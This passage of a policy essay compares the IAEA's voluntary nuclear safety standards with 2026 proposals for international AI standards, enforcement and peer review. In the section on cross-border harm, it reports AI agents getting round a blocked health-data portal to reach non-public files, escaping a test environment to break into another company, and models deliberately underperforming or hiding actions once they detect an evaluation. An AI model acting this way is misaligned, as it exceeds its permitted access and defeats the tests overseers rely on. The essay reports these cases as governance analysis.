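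Belfield sees remarkable agreement among leading states that frontier AI could threaten national security. He concedes that scientists have not reached a consensus, but expects tests of new models to supply the missing evidence. Those tests may well show whether a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon, but they cannot determine how much help is too much, which the committees that write standards would also have to agree on.

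Slowness is probably the hardest objection to answer for the safety standards, since a new one takes at least two and a half years. Afina and Lewis, in Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), preferred an agency inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses scientific evidence for governments. They also suggested expanding an existing body such as the International Telecommunication Union. They thought its mix of standards and regulations suited a fast-changing technology because a World Radiocommunication Conference revises them regularly. But that conference meets only every three to four years, which is no faster than the IAEA's process. A scientific panel might report more often, but its reports would be even softer than the IAEA's standards because they would not specify what a regulator should require.

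Some writers who studied the analogy in 2023 neither fully endorsed nor rejected it. Backovsky and Bryson, in a journal article for the Serbian think tank CIRSD (2023), offered counterarguments to the critics and asked where the parallel stops. Law and Ho drew on the IAEA's dual mission to promote and control nuclear technology. Hatz places the pair among those who think copying any single institution whole would be a mistake.

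### Standards that carry a penalty

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes enforcing standards through trade. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies or individual AI projects, as meeting minimum standards of oversight. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell AI chips to those countries.

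The organisation could make these bans a condition of certification, so a state that kept trading freely with an uncertified partner would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual problem with international enforcement, where each state hopes others will bear the cost of punishing an offender. Under this scheme, states would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

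The model comes partly from aviation. ICAO audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. If the FAA decides that a country falls short of ICAO standards, it can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related policies. Shipping is similar. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) cannot punish anyone, but ports can detain or turn away ships from states that do not comply with its key standards.

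Trager and colleagues say their plan differs from an IAEA for AI because domestic regulators, not an international body, would apply the standards and deal with local companies. This does distinguish the plan from IAEA safeguards, but the IAEA's safety standards have always left both jobs to national regulators. Compared with the safety standards, the plan's new elements are the audit and the trade penalty.

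The two models overlap in the transport of radioactive cargo, where ICAO and IMO codes make the IAEA's provisions binding. The IAEA's standards have been written into law most fully in this area, which suggests that a voluntary text benefits a good deal from having a trade rule behind it.

The penalty depends on large markets joining. If the United States or China stayed out, an uncertified country could still trade with it. Customs officers would also need to know which goods involved uncertified AI, which is much harder than identifying an aircraft or a ship. Trager and colleagues assume that states first reach sufficient consensus on minimum standards, so the objection about disagreement over risk still applies to their plan. The plan addresses the later problem of a state that has accepted the standards but is tempted to ignore them.

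### The proposals of 2026

By 2026 OpenAI had moved towards shared standards, though at first it still proposed a reward for following them. In a Financial Times article on 1 July, Sam Altman called for a US-led international forum to set accepted standards and analyse AI's capabilities and risks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he named the IAEA as a model, along with aviation safety rules and international financial standards. The forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules".

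That condition resembles the IAEA's rule for projects it assists, which has little influence on countries that need no help. The condition could affect more countries in AI, because most have no frontier developer and would depend on access to foreign models. It would still have little influence on China, which has its own models.

Some observers thought even this was too soft. SiliconANGLE reported that analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, wanted the G7 governments to accept the industry's offer of help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has argued for rules closer to those of the US Federal Aviation Administration.

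OpenAI's next proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, followed on 21 September and is the closest of these plans to the IAEA's safety standards, at least in legal form. The standards would not be licences or approval requirements. In *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, Constantin (2026) quoted the company as saying that national governments "would decide whether and how to incorporate these standards" into their own law. The IAEA would have been at least as good an example as the two she reported the company using, aviation and finance, in which governments follow common technical rules but keep their own authority.

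The work would go through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, and build on the network of AI safety institutes. OpenAI suggested three subjects:

- how to measure AI's progress in developing its own successors, and how much research inside a company runs without people
- which automated research should trigger immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

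Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that the incident standards would cover both pre-release tests and real-world events.

Much of OpenAI's list covers measurement and reporting, which is a sensible place to begin, but the list places fewer duties on operators and governments than the IAEA's Requirements do.

Earlier in September, OpenAI urged the US Congress to pass mandatory national requirements for the most advanced systems, including testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). It said it would support state laws until Congress acted. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI also promised to work with other leading developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Binding national rules combined with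 a voluntary international text would match the nuclear arrangement fairly closely, but without the national rules, only the voluntary part would remain.

Altman took the case to the UN Security Council on 23 September, where leading AI developers urged governments to establish international safety standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. Guterres had called for coordinated international action a week earlier. Neither call settled whether any resulting measures should bind states. President Trump said that the United States "rejects" global governance, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Voluntary standards are easier to reconcile with that position than an inspectorate or a trade penalty would be, but OpenAI is counting on the US government to lead the effort.

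American leadership may also put off China. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, concluded from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. A rival has less to fear from a voluntary standard because it can decline to adopt it. But the rival still has reason to care who writes the standard, which helps explain why the IAEA opened its committees to every member state. China is not among the ten countries whose safety institutes Constantin lists in OpenAI's plan. American and Chinese officials were instead discussing a separate dialogue, in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

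## Do the same conditions hold for AI?

In late 2026, AI meets none of the six conditions as fully as nuclear power does. Four hold in part. The other two, an agreed way to measure harm and regular review between states, are missing and are probably the hardest to supply.

### Harm that crosses borders

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself, entered a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. OpenAI was running the agent in an internal evaluation that involved finding statistics. When the portal blocked the agent, it tried other routes and reached non-public files, according to White in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*. OpenAI told the Australian government by email twelve weeks later.

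In July another OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic described four cases in which its own models entered real outside systems during security tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026). In China, a standards committee working under the cyberspace regulator also warns of models that exploit flaws in a test environment and intrude into real systems (National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, 2026).

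A company in one country can do harm in another before either government hears of it, which is a good reason for common rules on reporting incidents. On 22 September, the EU and 21 national governments jointly backed international oversight of the most capable models, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

But this condition is only partly met. A state that lets its AI companies move faster than a rival state's may gain wealth and military power, while no state gains much abroad from running less safe reactors. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, acknowledged that the US government opposes international rules because it fears they would slow innovation. The harm from these incidents has also been small. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called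 the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. Chernobyl led governments to write four conventions, and an intrusion into health statistics is unlikely to do the same.

### Who could make a standard a condition of release?

The European Union has the clearest powers. Its AI Act is binding, and since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce it against providers of general-purpose models. The Office can demand access to a model, and the Commission can order the provider to withdraw it or fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU does not license these models before release, so a company would normally learn that it had fallen short only after releasing its model. The unit that evaluates models had just 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday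 with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The US government has shown that it can stop a model, but the rules are much less clear. An executive order of June 2026 set out a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not require a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that this amounts to licensing in practice.

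If so, an international text could one day supply the conditions for the licence. Companies and the public cannot easily tell what those conditions are now, because the administration was still refusing in November to release information about the framework. Other American proposals are more open but are not yet law. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes California's plans for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would set a national minimum.

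China may be the best placed of the three to make a standard a condition of release. Since 2023, most companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator. In 2024, Technical Committee 260 wrote the document specifying what the assessment covers. Framework 3.0 is guidance, but the same committee could include parts of it in later requirements. The committee also calls for countries to align their rules and technical standards through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted. It is unclear whether China would accept a text drafted under American leadership.

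Australia plans to create such a regulator. It announced on 10 November that a new AI safety body would penalise companies that break mandatory security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The announcement came about seven weeks after the government disclosed the Medicare breach, but the government still has to pass the law. The condition is partly met, and the largest gap is in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

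### No millisievert for AI

AI law's closest equivalent to the sievert is a count of the computing operations used to train a model. Under the AI Act, a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to pose systemic risk, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Regulators can check that figure with a company's help, but it measures how much computation went into a model rather than how dangerous it is. A newer, more efficiently trained model can be more dangerous than an older one that used more computing power.

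Evaluations come closer to what regulators want to know. They can show that a model can do something specific, such as carry out a multi-step cyberattack on a test network. They are weaker evidence that a model cannot do something, because better instructions or tools may bring out an ability that the testers missed. The model being tested can also distort the result, which is not a problem when measuring radiation. Committee 260 notes that some models that detected an evaluation have deliberately done worse or hidden what they had done.

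A capability threshold links a test result to a duty. For example, if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, its developer might have to add certain safeguards before release. This makes duties more predictable, and regulators in different countries could compare results if they ran the same test in the same way. But someone has to set the threshold. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, called for independent tests against "agreed thresholds", but governments have yet to agree on them.

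The pace of AI makes agreement harder. An IAEA standard takes at least 31 months to produce. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), an independent tester, counted four models released by Google DeepMind in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026. A test that separates safe models from dangerous ones when drafting starts may be useless by the time a committee approves the standard. Some AI texts are revised or reviewed faster than nuclear ones. China has revised its framework every year since 2024, and the AI Office will review the EU's code of practice at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

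The best reply is that many useful standards need no unit of harm. The IAEA's first safety principle makes the operator responsible for safety without specifying a dose. Rules on who inside an AI company is responsible for risk, or how soon the company must report a break-in, would not go out of date with each new model. That is a fair case for starting with such rules, but AI still does not meet the condition on measuring harm, and regulators would have no common answer to whether a particular model is safe enough.

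### When the experts work for the firms

AI safety institutes have begun to form a community like the one around the IAEA. Their international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members, and has since run joint tests to compare methods. China was not a member. The network is also much younger than the IAEA's standards programme, which dates from 1958.

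Some of the institutes belong to government departments that also promote industry. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, and Australia's institute is part of the industry department. Japan's nuclear regulator was in a similar position before Fukushima. An institute that only tests models and gives advice may need less independence than a regulator, but its independence will matter more if governments start to act on its results.

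Much of the expertise is inside the companies. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

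The companies modeled the AI body on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. Stan found no account of what enforcement powers the AI body would have.

The companies originally wanted federal oversight. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a draft executive order on this stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. 李 also reports that the first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta and many developers of open models.

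Most members of the IAEA's committees are regulators, who do not sell reactors. At the Standards Authority, the companies that write a test would lose money if their own models failed it, so they have a reason to choose tests they already pass or that smaller rivals cannot afford. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the second outcome, especially for open models.

Leaving the companies out would not work well either, because they know the most about how their models fail. The working group has reportedly considered independent researchers as scientific advisers, including Beth Barnes, who founded the model evaluator METR, though it had not approached everyone on its list. Government institutes could also check the group's tests against their own if they have enough staff, but some members of the group doubt that the American centre does. This condition is partly met.

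### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit, much the same access as its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it compared them to the examiners that bank supervisors place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

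Having people work inside a company for months goes further in one respect than the IAEA's short missions, because they can see how the company behaves when nobody has prepared for a visit. They also see the models before the public does.

However, the evaluators examine companies, whereas a nuclear mission examines a state's regulator and laws. METR can report that Anthropic's safeguards are weak, but it has no mandate to tell the US government that its regulation is weak. Nuclear reviewers can cite the IAEA standards, but AI evaluators have no equivalent international text, so their findings about two companies may be hard to compare. Each state that questions others under the Convention on Nuclear Safety must also answer their questions in turn, whereas the evaluators have no frontier models of their own to submit for review.

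States do not yet hold regular peer reviews on AI, so this condition is unmet. The nearest equivalent is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought 170 countries to Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in May 2027, according to Finlay. It gives governments a regular meeting, but not the duty to report and answer questions that makes the nuclear meetings a review. Finland and Norway lead the call for an international body to monitor AI safety, which could conduct such reviews if enough states with leading AI developers joined.

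### Reasons to comply

Access to the European market is the strongest outside incentive. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that as enforcement approached, OpenAI explained how its work matched the EU's voluntary code. A company could avoid the rules by keeping a model out of Europe, but it would lose a large market.

Access to advanced chips is a less promising reward. Governments already use it against economic rivals, and Committee 260 lists supply cut-offs caused by export controls among the risks to AI security. A government that sees chip controls as coercion will be slow to trust an offer of chips in return for following safety rules.

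A ministry can write a standard into its purchasing contracts without any new law, but it first needs an agreed standard to cite. Insurers could also demand good practice in return for cover, though some seem more inclined to avoid AI risks altogether. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several had asked American regulators for permission to exclude them from their policies.

Liability may prove more useful. Advisers to the Australian government have suggested a criminal offence for a company that develops a harmful model and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". A recognised international standard would be an obvious way for a court to decide what was reasonable. The condition is partly met, mostly because of the EU.

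### How the EU's Code of Practice gains legal effect

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI shows how a voluntary text can gain force without becoming law. Independent experts wrote it, and the AI Office published the final version on 10 July 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Commitment 8 of the safety chapter covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to assign four jobs: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work on it, and providing assurance that the work is sound. Each signatory must describe the arrangement in a document called a Safety and Security Framework.

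The legal duty behind this is Article 55 of the AI Act, which has required providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks since 2 August 2025, but gives little detail on how. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that on 1 August 2025 the Commission gave its opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Article 55 and of Article 53, which covers all general-purpose models. Companies that sign the Code can then use it to show that they comply with the Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the Act allows this until a formal standard takes over.

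A company may refuse to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, but it must then show by other adequate means that it meets the same legal duties. IAEA Safety Guides work in a similar way.

The Code became more important in practice when the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. On 24 August, the Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office expected providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters another way. Even a company that rejected the Code therefore has to consider it when preparing its answers.

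Lawyers have also started to read the Code like a statute. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets Commitment 8 by its ordinary meaning, legal context and purpose. It compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist for Measure 8.1. A provider could choose other arrangements but would have to explain them to an office that has the checklist.

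The Act offers two ways to give such a text more force. The Commission can approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. European standards bodies can also write a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the Commission requests to support a law. Unlike the Code, a harmonised standard gives companies that follow it a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must treat them as compliant unless they can show otherwise.

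The Commission had not requested a standard on general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps updated. The experience with high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, is discouraging. The Commission requested those standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request, which is about as long as the IAEA's process takes.

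The EU had meanwhile postponed the law, partly because the standards were late. Most rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Leaving the details of a law to voluntary standards saves a legislature work, but delays in drafting the standards can then delay the law.

The Code is a European text, so it is not yet an example of a state adopting an international AI standard. The AI Office could add an international text on testing or incident reporting when it next reviews the Code, or the text could become part of a harmonised standard once the Commission requests one.

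### What became of the Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are the closest AI has come to an international voluntary standard with a deadline. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain at what point a model's risks would become intolerable, and each company promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that point.

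In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies that had published safety policies. That is a decent result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it, and the twelve included most of the leading American developers. But eight signatories had not published a policy, which was the easiest part of the promise to check, and publishing a policy does not prove that a company follows it. One planned task of the labs' Standards Authority is to settle how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, which suggests that those promises were not clear enough.

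Companies continue to make new AI safety pledges. In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

The Seoul promise has lasted better where legislators and regulators adopted the same idea. The Safety and Security Framework in the EU's Code closely resembles the document that companies promised in Seoul. California went further with SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. A company that ignored its Seoul promise in February 2025 broke no law. But if it now sells one of the most capable models in the EU, the AI Office can ask how it manages the risks and fine it if the answer is inadequate.
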